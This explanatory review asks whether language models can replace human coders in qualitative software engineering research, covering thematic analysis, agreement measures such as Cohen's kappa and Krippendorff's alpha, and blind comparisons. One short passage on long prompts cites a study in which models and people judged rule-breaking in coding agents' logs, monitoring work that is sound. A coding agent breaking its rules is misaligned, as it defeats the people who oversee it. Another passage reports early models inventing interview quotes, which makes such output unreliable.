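# Can large language models replace human researchers in qualitative software engineering analysis? The empirical evidence

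## Qualitative analysis in software engineering and what replacing the researcher means

Qualitative analysis is the interpretation of non-numerical material, usually text, to answer a research question. In software engineering, the text comes from people who build or use software, and the questions are about how they work, such as why a team ignores a tool, how reviewers reach a verdict, or what users complain about. Researchers read the text, attach short labels to passages, and use the labels to build an account of what is going on. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, some researchers have given parts of this job to large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large amounts of text that can label, summarise and write it. How much of the job LLMs can do depends on the task and the model. Most published tests used models from 2023 to 2025, and stronger ones are now available.

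Some of the text that researchers analyze exists only because they asked for it, such as interview transcripts and answers to open survey questions. Developers and users produce the rest for their own purposes, such as comments on each other's changes in code review, discussions of reported problems ("issues"), and app store reviews. Treude (2024), in *Qualitative Data Analysis in Software Engineering*, adds commit messages, the notes that developers attach to each change, and shows why such material is hard to interpret. A search on the hosting site GitHub for commit messages containing "big change" returned more than a million hits, and a search for issues containing "nothing works" returned more than 100,000. A reader has to work out from the context what changed or what did not work. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) nevertheless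 cites research that used qualitative data to study the reasoning behind code review comments and the barriers that keep developers from adopting automated tools.

Reading the data takes a long time. Ernst and Treude (2026), in *GenAI Is No Silver Bullet for Qualitative Research in Software Engineering*, give the example of Rashina Hoda's study of agile teams. It had 58 interviews of an hour each, which at 20 pages an hour make over a thousand pages to correct, read and reread. They call that rate conservative, but it looks high. The 15 interviews that Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* ran to 177 pages, about 12 each, and at that rate Hoda's transcripts would be nearer 700 pages. Barros, Azevedo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model for Qualitative Research*, say that coding a large dataset manually takes weeks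 or even months.

Ernst and Treude name reasons to have several people code besides sharing the labour. When two coders label the same passage differently, the definitions may be unclear or the text may support two readings. A second reader may also notice a missing label or a negative case, which is a passage that contradicts the explanation the team was settling on and can matter more than many passages that fit it.

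### From a quotation to a theme

In a hypothetical interview about code review, the practice of having colleagues read a change before it goes into the product, a developer says, "I've stopped commenting on small things. Last time I did, it turned into two days of back and forth."

A coder now gives this passage a code, which here means a short label for what the passage is about, not source code. In deductive coding, the codes are set beforehand in a codebook. In *Approaches to thematic analysis*, Braun and Clarke (2023) say that a strict codebook gives each code a label, a definition, instructions for recognising it, exclusions and examples. If the codebook for this study contains "slow review", "unclear standards" and "hostile tone", most coders would choose "slow review". Some might hesitate over "hostile tone", since two days of back and forth may have been a quarrel. Treude recommends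 writing explicit rules for such cases and testing the whole guide on a sample of the data before the real coding starts.

Inductive coding, also called open coding, starts without a list of codes. One coder might label a passage "withholding minor criticism" and a colleague might label the same passage "avoiding long arguments", and neither would be wrong. Treude gives the example of a real tweet in which a programmer asked for sponsorship to pay for coffee while fixing other people's bugs. A coder could label it narrowly, as spending sponsorship income on coffee, or broadly, as support for open-source work. The researchers who studied this and other tweets ended up with categories in between, such as "generic advertisement" and "donation appreciation", after several rounds of revision.

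Coders also choose how deeply to read. The semantic meaning of the quotation is what the developer says outright, that small comments take too much time. The latent meaning is what the quotation implies. Nobody forbade the comments, so the developer seems to have learned that objecting has negative consequences, and perhaps that this team thinks well of reviewers who approve quickly. Two sentences can't prove that, but a coder who has read the other interviews or knows the team can judge it better.

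Suppose other interviews yield the codes "approving a senior colleague's change unread" and "raising problems in private chat". An analyst might join the three codes into a theme called "silence keeps the peace". A theme is a pattern of shared meaning that helps answer the research question. "Problems with code review" would be a weaker grouping, which Braun and Clarke call a topic summary. It collects everything people said on a subject, whether or not the remarks share an idea. A researcher can write down a topic summary before reading any interviews, but developing a theme of shared meaning takes long work with the data.

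### The six phases of thematic analysis

Thematic analysis is a family of methods in which researchers read the data, code it, and develop themes from the codes. It is among the most used qualitative methods in software engineering. Many researchers follow the six-phase version that Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke published in 2006 and revised in 2022.

| Name in 2022 | Name in 2006 | What the researcher does |
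|---|---|---|
| 1. Familiarising yourself with the dataset | Familiarising yourself with the data | Reads and rereads everything |
| 2. Coding | Generating initial codes | Labels the passages that may help answer the research question |
| 3. Generating initial themes | Searching for themes | Clusters codes with a similar meaning into candidate themes |
| 4. Developing and reviewing themes | Reviewing themes | Explores the clusters further, then reworks or drops candidates |
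| 5. Refining, defining and naming themes | Defining and naming themes | Settles what each theme covers and writes its definition |
| 6. Writing up | Producing the report | Sets out the themes with extracts as an answer to the research question |

Braun and Clarke chose the new names to correct misreadings. In *Everything changes… well some things do*, they use "phases" rather than "steps" because the researcher moves back and forth between them, and an experienced researcher may hardly notice where one ends and the next begins. They dropped "searching for themes" because the phrase led readers to think that themes already exist in the data. In their view, the researcher generates themes by interpreting the data, drawing on training, values and experience.

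If themes lay in the data, an evaluator could score a model by counting how many of the true themes it found. If researchers make the themes, there is no true list, so the evaluator has to judge whether the model's themes are well supported and useful.

### Approaches that seek agreement, and one that does not

Some researchers who do thematic analysis don't share that view. In what Braun and Clarke call coding reliability approaches, the aim is accurate coding. Several people, ideally including some who are new to the topic, apply the same codebook independently, and a statistic measures how far they agree beyond chance. Researchers who use these approaches treat high agreement as evidence that the coding is sound, and their own slant as bias.

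Reflexive thematic analysis, Braun and Clarke's own approach, instead treats the researcher's perspective as a resource and part of the method. Codes change as the researcher's understanding grows, and there is often only one coder. Agreement is not the aim because there is no one correct coding. Analyses still vary in quality, since themes can be stronger or weaker and deeper or shallower. Codebook approaches fall in between. Teams use a codebook to record the analysis as it develops and to divide up a large dataset, but not to prove that they coded accurately.

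Comparing a model's labels with a person's therefore makes sense for coding reliability work but much less sense for reflexive work, where researchers dispute whether to use a model at all. Even in coding reliability work, good agreement scores may come disproportionately from shallow analysis, because Braun and Clarke point out that coders reach high agreement most easily with broad codes that stay near the surface of the text. The word "latent" also means different things in the two approaches. In agreement-seeking studies, a code may count as latent merely because the speaker did not use the exact words, while in reflexive work the term refers to what the speaker assumes or leaves unsaid.

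### How a language model codes

Researchers tell a model how to code data by writing a prompt, a text instruction sent with the data. For deductive coding, the prompt contains the research question, the codebook and the passage to be coded. It may also include a few passages that people have already labelled (few-shot prompting) or none (zero-shot prompting). For inductive coding, instructions on what a good code looks like replace the codebook. Martinez Montes and colleagues, who used models from early and mid 2025, gave them the role of a software engineering researcher, the goal of the study, the research question, some context and coding principles. The principles were to keep codes succinct and specific and to use verb forms in "-ing". The models had to answer in JSON, a text format with named fields, which held the passage, its codes, an explanation and any sensitive information. A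 short script can read thousands of such answers into a table. The prompt went through eight versions. With early versions, the models produced codes that were too broad and passages that no interviewee had spoken. The final version asked for the interview and line number of every passage, and the researchers checked the excerpts against the transcripts.

### Three meanings of "replace"

A model may replace one coder out of two or three. People still write the codebook, and at least one person labels the same passages, so researchers can compare the two sets of labels and discuss disagreements. To justify the replacement, a researcher needs to show that the model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Ernst and Treude note that existing work has looked mainly at this case, in narrow tasks, and leaves open whether a model can replace several coders at once. Besides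 matching a colleague's labels, a second coder also needs to object when the codebook is wrong.

A model may also replace all the coders. People write the codebook, perhaps check a sample, and let the model label the rest. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, cite a comparison in which annotation with GPT-4 took two days and cost about 122 dollars, while a comparable job with paid online workers took several weeks and cost 4,508 dollars. But no second reader checks most of the labels, so any systematic error by the model biases the study's counts. Running the model twice does not help much because, as Baltes and colleagues warn, a model can be consistently wrong.

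The most ambitious replacement is that of the analyst, who decides which codes belong together, what they mean, and how they bear on the research question. A model that labels the invented quotation "withholding minor criticism" is coding, but it takes on the analyst's role when it concludes from forty such passages that silence keeps the peace in these teams. Baltes and colleagues treat the analyst's work as a separate role, synthesis, and found few published examples in software engineering. This role also needs different evidence, because agreement on labels is only weak evidence that a theme is insightful or that the model hasn't overlooked the one interview that contradicts it.

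All three differ from simulating the people under study. Some researchers ask a model to answer interview questions as a junior developer, then analyse the answers. Baltes and colleagues call this using LLMs as subjects, and see no compelling evidence that models can simulate human participants accurately. When a model only codes, a sceptical reader can check its work against the transcript of what real people said. A simulated interview has no such transcript. Results on coding therefore can't be used to judge synthetic participants, or the reverse.

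### How much evidence there was in 2024

Two mapping studies, which survey a field's published research, date from late 2024. *Applications and Implications of Large Language Models in Qualitative Analysis* (de Morais Leça, Valença and colleagues, 2024) searched leading software engineering venues, journals on information technology and research methods, and three digital libraries, and kept 20 of the 2,574 papers found. Almost all the work used ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Nine of the 20 studies reported savings in time or effort, and 11 reported inconsistent or inaccurate output.

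The paper addresses software engineers, but its evidence comes mostly from other fields. Only one of the 20 titles mentions software engineering. That study, by Felizardo and colleagues, tested whether ChatGPT could select papers for literature reviews. Judging by the titles, none of the 20 studies used a model to code what developers said or wrote. The interviews and documents came from healthcare, classrooms and public policy, among other settings.

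Barros and colleagues were stricter. They began with 354 records and ended with seven studies, partly because they required a description of the prompts. The study closest to software engineering, by Bano and colleagues on user reviews of apps, was the only one in which the model's analysis came out worse than the human one. Barros and colleagues classed five studies as equal to traditional methods and one, on song lyrics, as better. These verdicts are coarse because the form offered only better, worse or equal. ChatGPT filled in the form, and people checked doubtful cases. One of the "equal" studies used BERT, an older kind of language model that classifies text but does not hold a conversation.

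Two studies appear in both lists, which together contain 25 different studies. One dealt with what software users said and, judging by the titles, none dealt with what developers said. The searches may have missed some relevant work because both required a phrase such as "qualitative analysis" or "qualitative research", which would exclude a paper that spoke only of annotation. Even so, a software engineering researcher who wanted a model to analyze interviews in 2024 had to rely largely on results from other fields.

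The literature has grown since, though unevenly. Gomes, Selb and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering*, found 50 studies from 2020 to 2025 in 12 software engineering venues, covering 69 research tasks that involved models. In a corpus of the same size, *The Hidden Methodological Layer* (2026) counted 34 tasks in mining software repositories and three in survey-based research. Everyday practice seems to have changed more slowly. Ernst and Treude found 41 papers with qualitative coding in the 2025 proceedings of ICSE, the field's main conference, and CHASE, which is devoted to its human side. None reported using generative AI for the coding, though authors may have used it without saying so, since common software for qualitative coding now has built-in AI features.

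## How agreement between human and model coders is measured

The simplest way to compare a model with a person is to have both label the same passages and calculate the percentage on which they match. This percentage, called raw agreement, is hard to interpret when a code is rare, as many useful codes are. Two coders who seldom apply a code will match on most passages because both leave it out.

Suppose a person and a model each read the same 200 code review comments and apply the code "hostile tone" to 20 of them, but only 10 comments receive the code from both.

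| | Model applies the code | Model leaves it out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person applies the code | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Person leaves it out | 10 | 170 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The person and the model matched on 180 of the 200 comments (10 + 170), a raw agreement of 90%. But the model found only half of the comments that the person considered hostile.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa (κ), which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far two coders exceed the agreement that chance alone would give them:

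κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often the coders would agree if both used the code as often as before but picked the comments at random. They would both apply it to a given comment with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both leave it out with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the expected agreement is 82%. This gives κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

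A model that never applies the code matches the person on the 180 comments that the person also left uncoded, so its raw agreement is again 90%. But the expected agreement is now also 90% (0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1), so κ is 0. Real results can show a similar gap. In *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 74% and a κ of 0.26.

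κ also depends on how common a code is. If the person and the model had each applied the code to 100 comments and again disagreed on 20, the expected agreement would be 50% and κ would be 0.80. The same number of disagreements thus gives 0.44 for a rare code and 0.80 for a common one. For this reason Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, advise researchers to report how often each coder used the category, and to give more than one measure. One they describe is the Jaccard similarity, which ignores the passages that both coders left alone. It divides the cases where both applied the code by the cases where at least one did, here 10 / 30, or 0.33.

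A κ from a sample is also an estimate, and McHugh's 2012 guide for health researchers shows how to calculate a confidence interval for it. By that method, the κ of 0.44 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.68, even with 200 comments.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's κ compares two coders who labelled the same items. Many studies have more coders than that, and not everyone labels everything. Krippendorff's alpha (α) covers these cases by counting disagreements:

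α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of coders, missing labels, small samples, and ordered scales on which "agree" is closer to "strongly agree" than to "disagree" (Krippendorff, 2011, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*). Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, needed this flexibility. In one of their datasets, six people rated summaries of source code, but each summary got ratings from only three of them.

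When two coders label every item, α and κ are usually close. In the example, the coders disagree on 10% of comments and would disagree on about 18% by chance, so α is 0.45. The two measures differ slightly because α pools both coders' labels to estimate how common the code is, while κ uses each coder's own rate. The model that never applies the code therefore gets an α of −0.05, compared with a κ of 0.

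The choice of scale can matter more. For one set of ratings by four observers, Krippendorff calculates an α of 0.743 when the categories are treated as unordered and 0.815 when they are treated as ranks. Researchers who report α should therefore say which version they used. Ahmed and colleagues used the unordered version and report that switching to ranks made a negligible difference where it was possible.

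### Words for the numbers

Researchers often describe κ values in words. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* presents two common scales for doing so, Landis and Koch's from 1977 and Altman's 1991 adaptation of it.

| κ | Landis and Koch | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | No label |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Good |
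| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect | Very good |

These bands are conventions. Landis and Koch called theirs arbitrary, according to *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*. McHugh, writing with clinical laboratories in mind, considers anything below 0.60 inadequate. Vanbelle and colleagues advise against such tables altogether, because the agreement a study needs depends on its purpose, because people apply the bands to statistics they were never meant for, and because the labels hide the uncertainty. In the example, the κ of 0.44 falls in the "moderate" band, but its confidence interval runs from "fair" to "substantial".

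The study of security comments also uses the bands to judge whether a model can replace a coder. It interprets a κ between 0.6 and 0.8, for instance, as meaning that the model's codes are close to a human annotator's. But the bands alone can't support that judgment, because a κ of 0.5 may be poor on an easy task and as good as anyone gets on a hard one.

### The human baseline

Agreement between models and people should be compared with the human baseline, which is the agreement that people reach with each other on the same task. Ahmed and colleagues reported both, averaging the model results over three leading models of 2024: GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the question was whether a summary of source code was concise, α was 0.21 between models and people and 0.24 among people. When it was whether a change had fixed a warning from an analysis tool, α was 0.15 between models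 and people and 0.80 among people. The models agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with one another on conciseness, but much less well on the warnings.

Human error also limits the score of a model that makes no errors. Suppose that "hostile tone" applies to 20 of the 200 comments, and that a typical person finds 15 of them and wrongly labels 5 others. A flawless model would match that person on 190 comments, for a κ of 0.72. Two such people, making their mistakes independently, would agree with each other at about 0.52. A flawless model would therefore score above this human baseline but still far below 1. A model that only reaches the baseline probably errs about as often as a person does, provided that its errors are independent of theirs, since repeating human mistakes would raise its κ without making its labels more accurate.

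Some studies instead compare the model with the majority label of several people. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that this doesn't solve the problem, because individual people also depart from the majority. A person would not score perfectly either, and without knowing how well people score, nobody can tell whether the model's score is good.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a model falls within the human range. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well the model and that person match the remaining people. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper. It passes if, with this allowance, it does at least as well as the person left out in at least half of the comparisons, counting only statistically significant results. The test needs at least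 three people and between 50 and 100 items, and it works best when the same people label everything.

Omar and colleagues dropped that last condition. They drew three human labels for each item, swapped one for the model's label, and tested whether α fell by more than a set margin, which by default lets disagreement grow by a tenth. They tried 18 models, including several from 2026 such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, none of them from software engineering. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%). With the best of up to five prompting techniques for each case, they passed in 95 (47%), though choosing the technique after seeing the results gives a model several chances to pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one technique. With the step-by-step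 prompt, every model passed on one dataset and none passed on four others.

Passing the test means little if people barely agree with each other. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that labelled at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so they recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. The conciseness ratings, with human agreement of 0.24, would narrowly meet that threshold.

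Software engineering studies may not have the data for such tests. Both tests need ratings from three people, but for two of the ten tasks that Ahmed and colleagues examined, some or all items had ratings from only two. The human labels also have to be independent. In the study of security comments, people reached a κ between 0.93 and 0.98 on every code, but the second person checked labels that the first had already assigned. Accepting a colleague's label is easier than arriving at it alone, so this baseline is probably too high.

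### What agreement cannot show

Even a good baseline shows only whether a model could replace one of the human coders, not whether the human coders are right. McHugh quotes Cohen as writing that there is typically "no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments".

Two coders who trained together may share a misreading, and so may two models. On conciseness, people agreed with each other at an α of 0.24, and the three models at 0.74. The models may have applied the definition more consistently than people did, or they may have picked up the same habits from similar training data, and α would be the same in either case. Ahmed and colleagues warn that replacing more than one person with models can inflate a study's agreement for this reason. A bias that people and models share is even harder to detect, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that it limits every test that relies on human labels.

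Disagreement is not always an error. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of source code that runs whenever information about a file arrives, but prints a message only if that information concerns the file's status. A model had summarised it as "called when file status information has been received". When asked whether the summary was accurate, one person agreed, one disagreed and one strongly disagreed, while GPT-4 agreed. The summary is strictly wrong, because other kinds of information also trigger the source code, but it is a reasonable description of what the source code is for. The three people may have understood "accurate" differently.

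In interpretive work, differences between coders can be the finding. Suppose two experienced developers read a curt review comment as normal and a newcomer reads it as hostile. A model that agrees with the majority would score well, but the study might miss the reading that other newcomers share. Omar and colleagues found the same effect in simulations where annotators formed a larger and a smaller group with different views. A model that matched the larger group usually passed, while one that matched the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated. For studies of disagreement, they suggest testing each group separately or failing any model that raises agreement too much.

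### A blind test of human and model coding

Testing whether lower agreement means worse coding requires someone to judge the labels without knowing who assigned them. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, July 2026) reports such a test. It used 2,560 messages that teachers and other school staff had sent to an AI platform, from 500 conversations between June 2025 and June 2026. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the company Colleague AI.

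The codebook had 72 codes for what a message was about, such as grading or planning a lesson, and a message could get several codes or none. Three people with backgrounds in education coded the messages after three rounds of practice. They also wrote the definitions given to the models. The blind test included five models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and the much older GPT-4o. Each model got the same prompt with the full codebook and coded one message at a time.

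A typical message gets only one or two of the 72 codes, so any two coders will agree that about 70 don't apply. Liu and colleagues therefore used the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of codes both coders assigned to a message divided by the number that either assigned. It averaged 0.52 between people, on about 285 messages that all three had coded, and 0.30 between people and models. The models were clearly worse by the usual standard, which compares their agreement with people to the agreement between people.

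Then an expert with a doctorate in education and school teaching experience, who had taken no part in the coding, compared 855 pairs of code sets. Each pair was for a single message and was presented in random order, without names. The expert could prefer either set, accept both or reject both. In 555 of the pairs, one set came from a person and the other from a model, and the expert preferred one set in 515 of these. The expert chose the person's codes 265 times (51.5%) and the model's 250 times (48.5%), a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.537).

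| Model | Jaccard similarity with human coders | Share of decided comparisons won against people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 37.3% |

The even split is unlikely to come from the expert choosing more or less at random, because results differed between models. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost to people significantly more often than they won (p = 0.048 and 0.013). The overall tie depends on including these two. The other three models together won about 55% of their comparisons, which is not a significant lead.

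Liu and colleagues also ranked all eight coders with a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each coder's strength from head-to-head results. Claude Opus 4.8 came first, but it would beat the best human coder only about 52% of the time. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked above the other two human coders. Claude Opus 4.8 would beat GPT-4o about 71% of the time, so the choice of model made far more difference than the choice between the best model and the best human coder.

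The paper's title is a little stronger than this table supports. The three models that agreed most with people also did best in the blind test, so agreement did separate the stronger models from the weaker ones, but it failed as a way to compare models with people.

It also failed for individual codes. People agreed fairly well with each other on a code for skills in English language arts (0.48). When only one side in a comparison had applied it, the expert endorsed it 61% of the time if that side was a model and 30% if it was a person. Liu and colleagues conclude that the human coders shared too narrow a reading. The expert favored people on other codes, such as "Tiered Scaffolding" (adapting support to pupils at different levels), endorsing 86% of the human uses and 27% of the models'. Liu and colleagues list 12 codes where models did better and 15 that need people, mostly because those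 15 depend on an intention that the teacher did not spell out.

The results for single codes are the weakest part of the study. The median code had only 18 such comparisons, and the expert chose between whole sets, so a code's result could depend on the other codes in its set. A preference for fuller sets might also explain some of the pattern. The three stronger models assigned between 1.64 and 2.10 codes per message and people assigned 1.52, while GPT-4o left 41% of messages without any code. The study had only one expert, and a second would be needed to judge whether the fuller sets were better or just longer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another expert might have sided with the human coders.

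The study is most useful to software engineering researchers as evidence that an agreement gap alone doesn't show that a model codes badly. Models agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other, yet a blind judge had no overall preference between them. The win rates may not carry over to software engineering, because they come from one codebook, one kind of text and one judge. The closest software engineering material is probably short text, such as app reviews and issue comments, coded with a fixed codebook. The study did not test open coding or theme building. Martinez Montes and colleagues used a blind preference test on codes from software engineering interviews.

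Researchers can also check the answers to some software questions directly. Whether a change removed a warning is partly a matter of fact, so rerunning the analysis tool may settle it better than an expert's preference. A blind comparison makes more sense for questions like whether a comment is hostile, but it takes many judgements. Even with 515 decided comparisons, Liu and colleagues could only place the human share between 47% and 56%. A team that judged 50 pairs would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to identify a very poor model but not to choose between two good ones.

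## Labelling code and other software artifacts with fixed categories

Labelling with fixed categories requires the least interpretation from a rater. The rater reads an artifact, such as a function, a sentence from a requirements document or a warning from an analysis tool, and picks one answer from a short list. Researchers often need such ratings to evaluate new tools, because automatic measures such as word counts don't show whether a developer would find a generated summary accurate. The ratings are expensive. For one dataset that Ahmed and colleagues reused, professional programmers earned 60 dollars an hour to rate 420 summaries of source code, and each summary needed three ratings.

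### Ten tasks from five datasets

Ahmed and colleagues looked for published datasets that still contained each person's individual ratings, and found five. The first contains the 420 summaries. Raters said how far they agreed that each summary was accurate, complete, concise, and similar to a second summary of the same function. In the second, 11 people rated how well the names of 40 variables fit their values. For example, "name" is a poor fit for a variable that holds the number 2.5. The third contains sentences from requirements documents, and raters decided whether each one states a cause and its effect. The fourth contains 786 pairs of functions, which raters compared by their goals, operations and effects. In the fifth, two people decided whether a change to a program had dealt with a warning from a static analysis tool, which looks for likely mistakes without running the program.

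The six models were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 (70B) and Mixtral (8x22B), all from 2023 or 2024. They got nearly the same instructions as the human raters, plus a few examples with answers, usually three. Without examples, agreement with people was unsatisfactory even on tasks where the models otherwise did well. The three weaker models favoured particular answers. For example, Llama 3 kept choosing "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" rather than the two options in between. The averages below therefore cover only GPT-4, Claude and Gemini.

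| Task | α between people | α between people and models | α between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary is accurate | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Summary is complete | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Summary is concise | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Two summaries are similar | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Variable name fits its value | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Sentence states a cause and effect | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Functions have the same goal | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
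| Functions perform the same operations | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Functions have the same effects | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Change dealt with a warning | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

On seven tasks, agreement between models and people was about as high as agreement among people, or at most 0.07 lower. The best result was on function pairs, where people agreed strongly with each other and the models agreed with them nearly as well.

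On the other three tasks, people agreed clearly less with models than with each other. For the similarity of two summaries, α was 0.64 between people but 0.44 between people and models. For cause and effect, α fell by half, and for the warnings it fell nearly to zero.

### Why the models failed on warnings

Ahmed and colleagues did not test why the models did so badly on the warnings, so any explanation is conjecture. One possibility is that the prompts were too long. The warnings came with a lot of accompanying information and needed the longest prompts of all ten tasks, and models can lose track of what matters in a long text.

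Another possible explanation is missing background. In *Reducing human effort in rating software*, a 2025 article from Singapore Management University, Jones reports that Christoph Treude, one of the paper's four authors, distinguishes low-context tasks, where the rater has all the necessary information in front of them, from high-context ones. To judge a warning, a rater has to understand the change, the project's history and what the warning means. This explanation is plausible, but it does not explain the poor result on cause and effect, where the rater had to answer yes or no about a single sentence.

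The categories may also have been confusing. A warning counted as "closed" if it had disappeared from a later version of the program, and as "open" if it was still there. It was "unknown" if someone had deleted the file or changed it in a way that might have nothing to do with the warning. A model that saw only the change might struggle to tell "closed" from "unknown". But if all three models had misunderstood the categories in the same way, they would have agreed with each other, and their agreement was only 0.12. They may have misread the categories in different ways or been close to guessing.

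Later work gives some support to the idea that length matters. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared models with people at spotting rule-breaking in the logs of coding agents, models that write and change source code on their own. Agreement ranged from almost perfect to below chance. Disagreements were concentrated in runs with exceptionally long logs, though rare violations also lowered κ. In an industrial study, *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), the best method recognised false warnings with 93% to 94% accuracy. Most of those warnings involved only short fragments of code, and the paper lists reasoning over long contexts as a remaining weakness. Neither study varied length alone. A future study could do that with the 200 warnings that Ahmed and colleagues used, by shortening the prompts in one run and adding project history in another.

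### A rule for replacing one rating

A researcher with a new task doesn't know in advance whether it will turn out like the function pairs or like the warnings. Ahmed and colleagues propose a way to find out before hiring all the raters:

1. Label three or four examples by hand and put them in the prompt.
2. Have several strong models label every item, and calculate how well the models agree with each other.
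3. If their α is above 0.5, let a model supply one of the human ratings for each item.
4. If it is lower, let a model supply one rating only for items where it is confident. People provide all the ratings for the rest.

Confidence here is the probability the model assigned to its own answer. Ahmed and colleagues used GPT-4 for this step because it performed best overall and they could see those probabilities.

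The third step relies on a pattern in the table. On tasks where models agreed more with each other, they also tended to agree more with people (rank correlation 0.65 across the ten tasks, p < 0.05). Conciseness is the outlier. The models agreed with each other on it but not with people, and Ahmed and colleagues point out that people did not agree with each other on it either.

Ten tasks is a small sample, and the tasks are not independent, since four concern the same summaries and three concern the same function pairs. The correlation also depends heavily on the two tasks where the models disagreed most (cause and effect, and the warnings). Without them, the averages in the table give a correlation of only about 0.42, which could easily be chance with eight tasks. The threshold of 0.5 is also imprecise, because no task had a model-model α between 0.39 and 0.66, so any cut-off in that range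 would have sorted the ten tasks in the same way. Ahmed and colleagues say that 0.5 may not work elsewhere.

To see how many ratings a model could supply, the researchers replaced one randomly chosen human rating per item with GPT-4's answer, starting with the items where GPT-4 was most confident and gradually adding the others. They stopped when α differed significantly from its value with human raters alone. On seven of the ten tasks, they could replace one rating for every item. On the other three, they could do so for only 60% of the items (cause and effect) or 50% (the warnings and the similarity of summaries).

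For similarity, the models agreed with each other at 0.68, well above the threshold, so the rule would allow a model to rate every item, but Ahmed and colleagues found that this lowers agreement significantly. The test is also lenient for small datasets. With only 40 variables, the human agreement on names and values was so uncertain that the test could have missed a fairly large drop.

### When models agree and people do not

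If strong models can't agree on a label, a researcher has good reason to doubt all of them. The rule seems less reliable when they do agree, because they may only share a bias.

In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a study of research questions in astronomy, two human readers agreed at a κ of 0.17, while two leading models from different companies agreed at 0.60. Every pair of models agreed more than any model did with a person. A researcher who applied the 0.5 threshold to those two models would have gone ahead with a task on which people had no common standard.

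High agreement between models may also be becoming normal. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used the same codebook to label what coding agents were doing. For the broad type of action, κ between pairs of models was 0.69 to 0.85. It was lower for finer distinctions, and all three models gave the same action and sub-action to 330 of 523 passages. If agreement between models now exceeds 0.5 on most tasks, passing that threshold is weaker evidence about any one task.

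Some researchers already use the rule more cautiously. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), a study of proposed changes to software, cites Ahmed and colleagues as showing that low agreement between models is a sign that a task is unsuitable for them. It uses labels from models only as a secondary check until people have verified them.

Agreement between people may also predict how well models agree with them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies that had labelled texts, for example for negative campaigning. In the seven studies where people agreed better, their average α was 0.61, and all models but one had an α with people of between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, people averaged 0.28 and the same models had between 0.29 and 0.44. But this predictor would have failed on the warnings, where people agreed well with each other. The low agreement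 between models would have revealed the problem there.

A direct check is safer than either. Ahmed and colleagues mention an alternative in which people label part of the data and the researcher compares their agreement with each other to their agreement with the model. This requires some human ratings, but it measures agreement directly instead of predicting it.

### How much work one rating saves

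The savings depend on how many ratings each item needs. With three ratings per item, replacing one human rating with a model's saves 33% of the rating work, or 420 of the 1,260 ratings for each question about the 420 summaries. With 11 ratings per item, as for the variable names, it saves only 9%. For the warnings, a model could supply one of the two ratings on half the items, which saves 25%. The saving is 30% for cause and effect and about 17% for the similarity of summaries.

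Replacing a second human rating with a model's would save more but inflate agreement, and the conciseness ratings show by how much. Three raters form three pairs, and the table's averages give the expected agreement for each mix of people and models.

| Raters | Average α over the three pairs |
|---|---|
| Three people | 0.24 |
| Two people and one model | 0.22 |
| One person and two models | 0.39 |
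| Three models | 0.74 |

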